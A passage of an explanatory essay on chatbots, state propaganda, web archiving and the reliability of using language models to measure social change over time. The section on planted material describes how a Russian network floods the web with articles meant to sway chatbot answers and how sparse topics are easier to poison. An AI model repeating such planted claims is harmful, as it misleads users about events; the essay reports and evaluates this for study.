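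The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases, but part of that increase may come from a change in the test. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion site, explains that the new models received an added instruction to continue the text directly. The researchers also changed the scoring, for both old and new models, to accept a match anywhere in the reply. The rerun did not repeat the extra-training experiment, so it provides evidence of the pattern in current models but not of its cause.

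Direct control still has a stronger effect than state media alone. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, R1 gave the answer more favourable to China on 99% of the questions.

### Material planted for models to find

Some publishers seem to write for machines on purpose. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network of sites called Pravda, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, says the network aims more to influence chatbots' answers than to persuade readers directly.

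NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR tested how well this works. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the six chatbots tested rebutted false stories about three-quarters of the time on average. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots corrected the false premise.

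The chatbots were also less likely than the search engines to leave a false story entirely unchallenged. NPR failed a page of search results only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page could pass because of one good link that a reader might never open. The chatbots' real advantage may therefore be larger than the one NPR measured.

AI summaries in search results did worse. They rebutted most of the false stories but left them unchallenged more often than ordinary links did. Google's summaries rebutted them most of the time, while Bing's usually failed to. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context. The first point is fair, but people who have just seen a false story are the most likely to ask about it.

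The result supports the sceptics of hidden drift, but it has limits. All the questions were in English, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story. A working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion, found that AI tools are less accurate when reliable sources are scarce and doubtful ones are plentiful, according to NPR. A monastery that makes international news soon attracts reliable reports, but a village massacre in 1943 may have only a handful of sources, which a few dozen planted articles could outnumber.

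Chatbots sometimes cite planted and state-run sites. In another test, NewsGuard asked how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Microsoft's Copilot cited an article from a network of 13 fake news sites, and DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Chinese chatbots seem especially weak at rebutting claims that favour China. In August, Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reported that seven of them failed to do so 53% of the time.

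### How much of this concerns the past?

Most of this evidence is about present politics. The Oversight Board asked about serving leaders and governments, and every false story in the NPR test was less than eight months old. Waight and colleagues asked mainly about leaders, institutions and political systems, although their search of the training text included documents about Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping. Censorship of events such as Tiananmen concerns memory directly, but the audits include few questions about such events.

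A chatbot's slant in favour of a government also doesn't necessarily hide change. Like any other error, it cancels out when someone compares two dates if it is equally strong for both. It would hide a decline in press freedom, for example, only if the chatbot overstated press freedom more under the present government than under the earlier one.

None of these audits asked about the same thing as it was at two different dates, so they can't show whether models give more flattering answers about the present than about the past. There is some reason to suspect that they do, at least for China. Several of the same researchers found in earlier work that government-authored news grew there over a decade under Xi, so models may have absorbed more official wording about recent years than about the 1990s. Researchers could check by asking models about one institution under successive leaders, in the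 country's own language and in English, and comparing the answers with dated records.

Slanted accounts written today could also shape what people later remember as normal. Someone who asks in 2050 what Chinese politics was like in 2026 may get an answer based on text that the government scripted at the time. Schoolbooks have done this for generations, as the memory scholars say, but a national schoolbook mostly reaches the children of one country, while training text from that country can influence a model that people use anywhere.

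The sceptics suggest comparing models from different countries. This works well for Tiananmen, because anyone who can use a foreign model can find out what DeepSeek leaves out. It works less well where the state has shaped most of the text in a language. Someone in Turkmenistan who asks only in Turkmen may get a favourable account of the government from US models too, and the agreement between models would seem to confirm it.

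## Whether the web record survives

When chatbots agree on a wrong account of the past, people can still correct it using dated records. But much of the record of the past thirty years is on the web, where owners can delete or rewrite their pages.

### Pages that vanish and pages that change

Link rot occurs when a web link stops working because its page has been removed or moved. Content drift occurs when the text of a page changes but its address doesn't. Suppose a police website states that a town had 1,000 burglaries in 1995. If the page disappears, a reader sees an error message and knows to look elsewhere. If the police change the figure to 940 without a note, the page still loads at its official address, and the reader has no reason to suspect that the figure was ever different. The new figure may be a sound correction, but anyone who compares it with a current count made by the old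 method will get the trend wrong. A chatbot that fetches the page will repeat the new figure.

Some changes to web pages are obvious. In 2011 Justice Samuel Alito of the US Supreme Court cited a web page in an opinion about violent video games. The address later lapsed, and someone bought it and posted a message about how quickly linked information disappears. A changed burglary figure would be much harder to spot.

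The Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) measured link rot in a random sample of nearly a million web pages. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies large parts of the web, had collected them between 2013 and 2023. When Pew checked in October 2023, about a quarter of the pages were gone, including 38% of those from 2013. Pew counted a page as surviving if it still loaded, even if its content had changed, so these figures leave out content drift.

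Researchers at Harvard have measured how often links stop working and how often the pages they lead to change. *Perma* (2014), by Jonathan Zittrain, Kendra Albert and Lawrence Lessig, found that half the links in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the material the justices had cited. *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web* (2021), by Zittrain, John Bowers and Clare Stanton, covers more than two million links in New York Times articles published since 1996. A program tested the deep links, which point to a specific page instead of a site's home page, and found 25% of them dead, and 72% of those from 1998. People then opened about 4,500 of the links that still worked and judged that 13% of the pages had changed significantly.

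Together, these results mean that of every 100 deep links, about 25 fail, 10 lead to a page that has changed significantly, and 65 lead to roughly what the reporter saw. A reader who follows all 100 will notice the 25 failures but probably not the 10 changed pages. The share of changed pages depends heavily on what counts as a change. In 2016, Shawn Jones and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the web pages cited in scholarly articles had drifted, but their test also counted small changes.

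A newer study from Old Dominion University in Virginia sampled 27.3 million addresses collected since 1996 by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco. It found that about 65% of them were dead in 2023. That is far above Pew's figures, probably in part because many of the addresses were much older. The Internet Archive reports that it has kept copies of about 15% of the pages that Pew found had vanished. On those figures, about 250 of every 1,000 pages in Pew's sample have gone from the live web, and the Internet Archive has copies of fewer than 40 of those 250. But Pew's sample covered pages of every kind, and archives visit major news sites more often than most other sites.

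### How a web archive makes a copy

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is the largest public archive of web pages, holding more than a trillion copies. Each copy goes through three steps, and material can be lost at any of them.

The first step is crawling, in which a program starts from a list of addresses, downloads each page, collects its links and repeats the process. The crawler misses pages that nothing links to, most pages behind a login, and any text added and removed between two visits. Nieman Lab's *Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet* shows how much the number of visits can vary. From January to mid-May 2025, the Wayback Machine collected 1.2 million copies of the home pages of 100 major news sites. From mid-May to the start of October it collected 148,628, a fall of 87%, after what the Internet Archive called a breakdown in some archiving projects.

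Site owners can also ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, which crawlers are supposed to read before downloading anything. Crawlers can ignore the file, so an owner who wants to be sure can have the server refuse their requests, which publishers call a hard block. Owners can also get the Archive to hide copies it already has. A search for the Des Moines Register in the Wayback Machine, for example, returns a message that the address "has been excluded".

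A web archive stores what the server sent, along with the date and time of the crawler's visit. An article from 2015 that the crawler first copied in 2019 may have changed in between. The visit may also have failed. Archive-It, the Internet Archive's service for other institutions, marks the dates on which a page was missing or its server was down, so that users don't mistake an error page for the original.

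Finally, replay software rebuilds the page. It changes the links to point to other archived copies and fills in each image from the copy nearest in time. A page from March can therefore appear with a chart from June, which matters if the chart contains the baseline. Pages that depend on live databases may not work at all. Many archives support Memento, a standard that lets software ask for the copy of a page closest to a given date. This makes it easier to compare copies from different institutions. Web Science and Digital Libraries Research Group's *Wayback Machine Upgrades Memento Support* (2013) describes the addition of Memento to the open-source version of the Wayback Machine, which other archives run.

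### Catching a silent edit

Suppose the Wayback Machine copied the police page on 4 March, 11 March and 2 April. The first two copies give 1,000 burglaries for 1995 and the third gives 940. The police must therefore have changed the figure between 11 March and 2 April. A reader can compare the two versions to see whether anything else changed, such as a note on the definition of burglary.

Artificial Wasteland's *When the Wall Went Up* applies this method to the robots.txt files of 90 websites to date when each began refusing a research project's crawler. Half of the date ranges are less than four days wide, and the width depends on how often the Archive visited. On the news home pages in Nieman Lab's analysis, the average gap between copies grew from about 16 minutes to more than two hours in 2025. That is still short enough to catch most edits, but months may pass between visits to a town's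 police page.

Archived copies show that a page's text changed but not why, and they miss any edit that the owner made and reversed between two captures. They can also clear someone of an accusation. In 2018, according to Nieman Lab, President Trump complained that Google's home page had not promoted his State of the Union address, and Google used the Wayback Machine's copies to show that it had.

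The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, says archived pages are often the only reliable record of a news story as it was first published. Publishers control their own archives, and those archives can have gaps. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, recalls a senior researcher at the New York Times saying that the paper uses it to find material missing from its own archives.

### Why publishers block the Internet Archive

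The New York Times now blocks the Internet Archive's crawlers, as do other publishers. Many publishers fear that AI companies shut out of their sites will take their articles from the Wayback Machine instead. In January 2026, Harvard's Nieman Lab examined the robots.txt files of 1,167 news websites and found that 241 barred at least one crawler it associated with the Archive. USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, owned most of those sites. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reported that the count had reached 382 by May, including 342 local outlets.

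The rise from 241 to 382 is an inexact measure of change. For the second count, Deck and Tameez added crawler names and checked more sites by hand, so some of the extra 141 sites may already have had blocks in January. Graham also told them that the Wayback Machine doesn't use one of the names in their count, so a site that bars only that name may not be blocking the Archive. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* cites a count of 23 major publications that bar "ia_archiverbot", which it calls the Archive's main crawler, but Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use that one either. The blocks at the largest publishers are real, however. The Times has confirmed a hard block, and Deck and Tameez found that five of the seven largest US local news publishers own sites in their count.

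The publishers' reasoning starts from a weakness in robots.txt, which can bar an AI company's crawler from a publisher's own site but not from copies of its articles elsewhere. The developer Nick Heer, quoted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), points out that neither the Archive nor the AI scrapers apply the original site's rules to archived pages. The Times says AI companies are using its articles on the Archive to compete with it, in breach of copyright. Robert Hahn, who handles licensing at the Guardian, worries most about the Archive's APIs, which let software request material in bulk. He regards the Wayback Machine as "less risky", according to *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. The Guardian therefore filtered out its articles but left in its home and topic pages.

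Graham replies in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that the fears are understandable but unfounded. The Archive limits download speeds, filters and monitors traffic, and responds to new scraping patterns. Its terms allow people to use the collections only for scholarship and research. Graham describes the Wayback Machine as collateral damage in a conflict between publishers and AI companies.

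When Nieman Lab made its counts, no news publisher had confirmed to it that an AI company had taken its articles from the Wayback Machine. The Guardian said it had acted as a precaution. But Reddit, the discussion site, said in 2025 that it had caught AI companies taking its data that way, as Willison noted at the time. According to The Next Web, a 2023 Washington Post analysis also found data from the Internet Archive in major AI training collections. These cases make the newspapers' claim plausible but don't prove it. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none occurred, because a download from the Archive leaves no trace in a newspaper's server logs, so the Archive would have to find it.

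Whoever is right about the scraping, the blocks damage the record. Most leave older copies in place but stop new ones, so the gap begins in about 2025, just as AI answers were becoming common. Someone in 2050 who wants to know how a local paper covered burglary in 2026 may find archived stories only up to 2025. Mike Masnick writes in Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* that historians will still find archived blogs and conspiracy sites from these years, but not the most careful reporting.

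That worry is greater for small local papers than for the Times, which many libraries hold in other forms. More than 2,100 US newspapers have closed since 2004. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in New York State, relies on old articles from papers that have closed or barely function, and says the work would be "incredibly difficult" without the Archive.

### Where the dispute stands

Lozo (2026) reported in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's* that Graham was in talks in April to regain access. Publishers have since concentrated on getting AI companies to pay. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that the Times, The Economist and the news agency AFP were among more than 40 new members in October of SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. If AI companies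 accepted such terms, publishers would have less reason to fear the Archive, but a payment agreement wouldn't by itself lift any blocks.

In August the Internet Archive and the EFF asked New York's governor to veto the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, arguing that a law aimed at harmful bots would also affect useful ones. The Archive is also training newsrooms to preserve their own work. The first group had 33 outlets, and the goal is 300 by the end of 2027, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026).

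Automated traffic has also made archives harder to access. In September, Graham apologized to people who had been unable to open the Wayback Machine, whose defences against waves of automated requests sometimes shut out human readers. Sakis (2026), in *Wayback Machine 429*, explains that the server counts requests by internet address, so one heavy user can block everyone on the same company network or VPN. Graham didn't say who was sending the traffic. MirrorWeb, which runs the web archive of Scotland's national records, now makes visitors pass a browser check, citing a recent increase in "automated AI crawlers".

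### Documents that survive but stay hidden

An archive can keep a document perfectly and still leave readers unable to find it. Archivists describe each item with a title, a date, some subjects and perhaps a summary, and search systems rely heavily on these descriptions. Since archives have far more material than their staff can describe, some institutions are testing whether AI models can write the descriptions. In experiments on e-books at the Library of Congress, models were good at identifying titles and authors but much worse at choosing subject headings, which readers depend on most when they don't already know which document they want.

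Suppose a county archive holds transcripts of 1,000 council debates from 2030 and 1,000 from 2050. Heated arguments broke out in 100 of the earlier debates and 200 of the later ones. The model that writes a description of each transcript labels all the heated arguments from 2030 correctly, but calls half of those from 2050 "lively discussion". A researcher who searches the descriptions for heated arguments will find 100 in each year and see no change, although every transcript is intact.

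A researcher can catch this error without reading every transcript. If they read 200 randomly chosen transcripts from each year, they will find rows in about 20 of the earlier debates and 40 of the later ones, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. The sample has to be random because one taken from search results would repeat the error. The archive can also help by marking which descriptions a model wrote and keeping the old descriptions when a newer model replaces them.

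AI can also affect the order of search results. Many newer systems convert the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then rank the documents by how close their numbers are to the query's. Someone who types "rudeness" can then find a debate about "abuse" that a simple word search would miss. But a document in dialect or a less common language may land far down the list, where few people look, and a chatbot that reads only the top few results will miss it.

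*The Right to Be Remembered* (Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy, 2025) points out that a chatbot can retrieve only material that someone has digitized and indexed, and that users rarely notice the gap because they get a fluent answer anyway. The paper proposes a right to be remembered, which would generally take precedence over people's right to have accurate personal data erased from AI models. Many people would lose privacy as a result, and a model's weights are a poor place to keep the record because nobody can look up a dated page in them. An archive that lets readers browse by date, and states how much of each year's material it holds, would do more to show them what is missing.

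### Ways to protect the record

Legal deposit is the most direct remedy for publishers' blocks. Deposit laws require publishers to give certain libraries a copy of what they publish. Since 2013, UK regulations have allowed the British Library and five other libraries to copy British websites without asking permission, so British publishers can't opt out as they can with the Internet Archive. Readers generally have to go to a library building to see the copies, which limits the harm to publishers but also means that few people will check a chatbot's answer there. The libraries copy most sites only about once a year, too rarely to catch many edits. The United States, home to 93% of the sites in Nieman Lab's May count, has no comparable system for websites.

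National web archives also protect against the failure of a single charity, but they depend on public money and on governments, which may want some pages to disappear. They can also fail without government interference, as when a cyberattack in October 2023 made the British Library's web archive unavailable for many months.

People can save a copy of a web page when they cite it. Harvard's law library runs Perma.cc, which stores the cited page and gives the author a lasting link to it. Anyone can also save a page with the Wayback Machine's "Save Page Now" tool, which has a limit of 150 copies a day for people who haven't logged in, according to Archive Team's *Internet Archive*. These copies preserve exactly what the writer saw, but only for pages that somebody thought worth citing, and few people would have saved a routine page of burglary figures in 1999.

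Unlike these remedies, cryptographic timestamps can prove that the archive itself left a copy unchanged. A program called a hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing even one digit in the file produces a different string. Suppose the county archive computes the hash of the 2030 transcripts and publishes it that year. In 2050 anyone can compute the hash again, and if the two strings match, the file is the same one that existed in 2030. The company Surety has used this method since the 1990s, publishing hashes in the classified pages of the New York Times so that nobody could alter them without changing every printed copy.

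The method also works for large collections. An archive can hash its files in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one string remains. For a million pages, it needs to publish only that string. Proving that one page belongs to the set takes about 20 other hashes, since 2²⁰ is just over a million.

A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that its contents are true or that the page ever appeared on the website it is attributed to, because a forger could timestamp an invented page as easily as a real one. It also can't restore a lost file. If the 2030 transcripts disappear, the hash is useful only for identifying a surviving copy.

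The oldest protection is to have several organizations keep copies. If each of three archives has a 10% chance of losing a page over 25 years, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three copies is 0.1%. Adding a 5% chance of one event that destroys every copy, such as the failure of a contractor that all three use, raises the risk to about 5.1%. More copies do little about a shared weakness, just as more AI models do little about errors they share. The archives need different owners, countries, funders and software, and they need to collect the pages separately, because three copies of one crawl have the same gaps.

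Publishers could allow this without giving AI companies anything new. A commenter on Masnick's article suggested that publishers send the Archive a private feed of their articles. The Archive would store the articles but not show them until an agreed date. Readers in 2027 would lose access, and the Archive would have to keep the files secure. But someone in 2050 could find out what a local paper reported about burglary in 2026.

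## Whether language models can measure social change when the models themselves change

A town that has kept its newspapers can look up how they covered the council in 2020. A team of readers would need months to work out whether thousands of articles have become more hostile since then, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. This is a weakness according to the hidden-drift argument, whose last premise is that the tools for detecting drift rely on the same AI systems.

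The danger is instrument drift, a change in a measuring tool that looks like a change in the thing measured. If the spring in a bathroom scale weakens, the scale will show its owner gaining weight even if the owner's weight hasn't changed. A change in a language model can likewise create a false trend or hide a real one.

### Coding texts and simulating people

In text coding, a researcher gives the model one text at a time with an instruction such as "Is this article hostile towards the council? Answer 1 for yes and 0 for no." The measurement is the share of ones in each year. In survey simulation, the researcher describes a person, for example a 45-year-old married Republican with a high school diploma, and asks the model to answer a question as that person would. Researchers call a set of thousands of such answers a silicon sample.

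*Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) covers 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and late 2025. Only 27 used language models as measuring instruments, for 47 coding tasks and 3 survey simulations. In those papers, the results were usually part of the main analysis.

The checks were often minimal, and the papers reported none for 8 of the 50 tasks. For 29 tasks, the researchers described the concept to the model in only a word or short phrase. One team, for example, asked whether posts were offensive without defining "offensive". Such brief descriptions are especially risky when measuring a trend, because the results depend on how the model interprets the term, and the next version may interpret it differently.

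### What went wrong with Google Flu Trends

This kind of instrument drift predates chatbots. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published such figures, but with a delay of about two weeks. Google compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points and kept the terms that matched best.

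With so many candidate search terms, some matched flu levels only because they were also popular in winter, such as searches about high school basketball, which Google's engineers removed. Flu Trends then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season, and Google revised it. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, at one point more than double the CDC's.

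Changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause of Flu Trends' two years of overestimates than news coverage of a bad flu season. The coverage may have prompted extra searches, but it can't explain errors that lasted so long. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone with a cold could now search for flu treatments because Google had suggested it, and Flu Trends counted these searches as signs of flu. Nobody outside Google could test this explanation fully, because the company never published the list of search terms Flu Trends used.

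The error could be detected because the CDC's figures came from doctors and laboratories. Combining Flu Trends with older CDC figures and recent errors would have cut its average error by about half, and would have been more accurate than using the older CDC figures alone. Search data was therefore still useful, as long as someone kept checking it against an independent source.

### When the company changes the model

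Language models change for similar commercial reasons. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of the numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 classified nearly 99% of the numbers as not prime.

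An earlier version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a test on 500 composite numbers, in which the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime. According to this critique, both versions were mostly guessing. The March version tended to guess "prime" and the June version "composite", so testing only primes made a change in the usual guess look like a loss of ability.

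When Chen and colleagues added their own composites, the March version still did much better. The two results probably differ because the tests used different composites. The critique used products of two primes above 30, such as 1,147 (31 × 37), which are hard to distinguish from primes. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

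A change in how a model labels articles can ruin a measurement even if the model's ability stays the same. If a new version starts calling borderline articles hostile, the measured share of hostile articles will rise. A check that used only clearly hostile articles would miss this, just as testing only primes was misleading.

Simulated survey answers changed just as quickly. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT play people who matched real respondents to a US election survey and rate their feelings towards various groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They ran one prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June answers were close to the April ones, but OpenAI updated the model on 25 June, and the July answers followed a different pattern:

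July score ≈ 19 + 0.75 × April score

A group that scored 20 in April would therefore score about 34 in July, while one that scored 80 would score about 79. Anyone who treated the two runs as surveys from different years would conclude that people had warmed to the groups they disliked, even though the prompt described the same people, living in 2019, both times. OpenAI kept the old version available only until September, so nobody could repeat the April run after that.

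Companies have since replaced all these models, but the problem remains. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive versions of several models to rate how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. They used two methods, a single prompt and a set of questions about each passage, and kept both fixed. The table shows how often the models' scores exactly matched human assessors' scores on one of the two test collections.

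| Update | Single prompt | Set of questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 52.1% to 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Llama 3-8B to Llama 3.1-8B | 23.0% to 35.9% | 14.1% to 31.1% |

The update to GPT-5 mini made one method worse and the other better. Even updates that improved overall results introduced some new errors. With the single prompt, the newer Gemini model got wrong 5.7% of the passages its predecessor had scored correctly. Most of these models are small and cheap, the kind a researcher with a million articles to code is likely to choose.

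Newer models aren't reliably better at simulating people either. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared simulated answers with those of 263 Lithuanian employees who completed a 68-question survey about their work. In 5 of 10 product lines, the newest model resembled the real respondents less than an earlier model did, and it wasn't clearly better in any of the 10.

Model updates often happen on a particular day, which makes them easier to detect than gradual changes in an instrument, such as a weakening spring. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on a materials science task and found a large jump in error on 20 November 2024, when OpenAI changed the model behind the service. A researcher who measures every week can see such a jump and suspect the tool, but one who measures only in 2020 and 2026 could easily mistake it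 for six years of social change.

Companies also withdraw models, which makes old measurements impossible to repeat. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of cases, the model's actual or planned retirement date fell before the paper appeared or within two years afterward.

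### When the researcher's choices change the result

Even if the model stays the same, another researcher might have chosen a different model or worded the prompt differently. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices affect a study's conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 labeling tasks from published studies, using several prompts for each, and used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported.

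The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest ones about half the time. With GPT-4o, a researcher would have missed about 32% of the real differences and found a difference in about 26% of the cases where there was none. Even when GPT-4o's labels revealed a real difference, the estimate of its size was off by 40% on average.

A dishonest researcher could produce wrong results much more often by trying combinations until one gave the desired result. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a false finding. When there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68%.

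Baumann and colleagues found more missed differences than false ones. This fits the hidden-drift argument, since a missed difference between two dates is a missed change. But they compared groups of texts mostly without regard to date, and the models they used are now old. Many of the errors also occurred when the real evidence was close to the threshold for statistical significance, where results from human coding are fragile too.

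*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) shows how much a prompt can affect a model's labels. An open model from Mistral classified texts about abortion by the position they took. It labelled 37.1% of them as against abortion when the prompt stressed safety, and 53.9% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Human annotators labelled 67.5% that way. If one team had used the first prompt in 2020 and another had used the second in 2026, their results would have shown a rise of nearly 17 percentage points, even though the texts hadn't changed.

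Some findings depend less on which model is used. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a reanalysis of a US trial of a reading programme, in which several models scored the pupils' essays. Every model's scores showed that the programme had helped, but the estimated size of the benefit varied considerably between models. A model may therefore be reliable enough to detect a large change but not to measure its size.

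Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose using changes in models as a safeguard against p-hacking. Researchers would publish their full method in advance, along with a rule for which future models qualify, then run the analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards. They couldn't adjust the prompt to suit that model because it wouldn't exist yet. In tests on two questions with known answers, repeating the analysis on the next model eliminated about 73% of the false results. This protects against researchers picking a convenient prompt, but the new model may still have its own bias.

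### When AI has written part of the text

Even a stable model can give a misleading trend if the texts change for reasons unrelated to the question. For example, a researcher might count enthusiastic words in scientific abstracts to find out whether scientists have become more enthusiastic. If chatbots now polish many of the abstracts, the count partly measures the chatbots' style.

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues measured this effect in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They predicted each word's 2024 frequency from its frequency before ChatGPT. The word "delves" appeared more than twenty times as often as predicted. If a word should appear in 1% of abstracts but appears in 5%, something has changed the wording of at least 4% of them. By combining many such words, they estimated that AI helped write at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. The pandemic had also produced a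 surge of new words, but those were mostly nouns for new subjects, while the surge after ChatGPT consisted mainly of verbs and adjectives that affect only style.

The words that mark AI-written text also change over time. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found that "delve" became less common in abstracts soon after people began pointing it out in early 2024, while "significant", another word that ChatGPT tends to use, kept becoming more common. A researcher who tracked only "delve" might have concluded that scientists were using AI less.

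The wordfreq project, run by Robyn Speer, estimated how often people used words in more than 40 languages, drawing on sources such as Wikipedia, film subtitles, news and social media. In September 2024 Speer announced that the project would stop updating its data, which runs to about 2021. The main reason was that AI-generated text had polluted the web, though Twitter and Reddit had also restricted access to their data. People can still use the existing data as a baseline, but the project no longer provides current figures to compare with it.

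Removing the AI-written texts would solve the problem if researchers could identify them reliably. Thomas and colleagues asked language models to pick out AI-written reviews in a set of scientific peer reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. The true share was presumably zero, but some combinations of model and prompt labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. Researchers can use old texts like these to measure a detector's false alarm rate. Suppose a detector flags 5% of the reviews from 2020 and 20% of those from 2026. If it catches every AI-written review and its false alarm rate hasn't changed, the true share in 2026 is about 16% (0.15 ÷ 0.95). But the false alarm rate may well change as people pick up phrases from chatbots.

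AI-written text can also change the models used to measure social change, because developers collect it to train new models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. This process is called model collapse, and it starts with the loss of rare material. For example, if a phrase appears in one text in 1,000, a model that reproduces that rate exactly still has a 37% chance of leaving the phrase out of all 1,000 texts it writes for its successor. The successor then can't learn the phrase from those texts.

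Keeping even 10% of the original articles in the training text made the decline much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse when researchers added AI text to the human text instead of replacing the human text with it. Adding is closer to what developers do. Models have improved greatly since 2023 even as AI text has spread across the web, so they have not collapsed in practice. They could still become worse at recognizing rare or local insults, which would matter to someone measuring hostility, but that remains a conjecture.

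### Correcting the model with hand-coded texts

The best repair for a model's coding errors is to have people code a random sample of the texts and use it to correct the model's result:

estimate = model's average over all texts + average of (human code − model code) in the sample

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and design-based supervised learning is a related method. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains why it works. The model's average result for a random sample should, on average, equal its average for all the texts. The formula adds one of these averages and subtracts the other, so the model's bias cancels on average and the estimate reflects the human standard.

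Suppose a model labels 30% of a region's newspaper articles as hostile in both 2020 and 2026. Researchers randomly choose 500 articles from each year and have people label them. In the 2020 sample, the model wrongly labels 25 articles as hostile and misses 25 hostile ones, so its total is correct. In the 2026 sample, it wrongly labels 10 and misses 40, perhaps because they use insults newer than its training text, so its total is 30 articles, or 6 percentage points, too low.

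| Method | 2020 | 2026 | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Model corrected separately for each year | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Model corrected by the average error for both years | 33% | 33% | 0 |

The last row shows a mistake that careful researchers could easily make. If they combine the two samples and add the average error of 3 points to both years, the figure for 2020 becomes 3 points too high, the figure for 2026 is still 3 points too low, and the rise still doesn't appear. They would also miss the rise if they checked the model in 2020, found it accurate, and never checked it again. To measure a change, researchers need a separate hand-coded sample for each date.

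The correction has a sampling error, because another 500 articles would give a slightly different result. For one year, the standard error is

√[(*d* − *b*²) / *n*]

where *d* is the share of articles on which the people and the model disagree, *b* is the correction and *n* is the number of hand-coded articles. In 2026, *d* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.06, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points. The figure for 2020 is also about 1.4. Together they give the rise a standard error of 2.0 points, so the 95% margin is about 3.9 points either way, and the true rise probably lies between 2 and 10 points. The researchers can be fairly confident that hostility increased, but not by how much. Halving the margin would take 2,000 hand-coded articles from each year.

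The 1,000 human codes alone would give a margin of 5.8 points, so the model is still worth using. But if it disagreed with people on 30% of the articles, the corrected margin would be 6.8 points, wider than without the model. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving a weak model less weight. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) also suggests keeping the model's probability for each label, such as a 55% chance that an article is hostile, instead of reducing it to yes or no. Free software already makes these corrections, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains.

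Some published checks are too small to help. Desai and colleagues cite one in which people checked 50 of 68,000 posts. With 50 articles from 2026, the margin of error on the correction alone would be 8.6 points, which is larger than the 6-point error being corrected.

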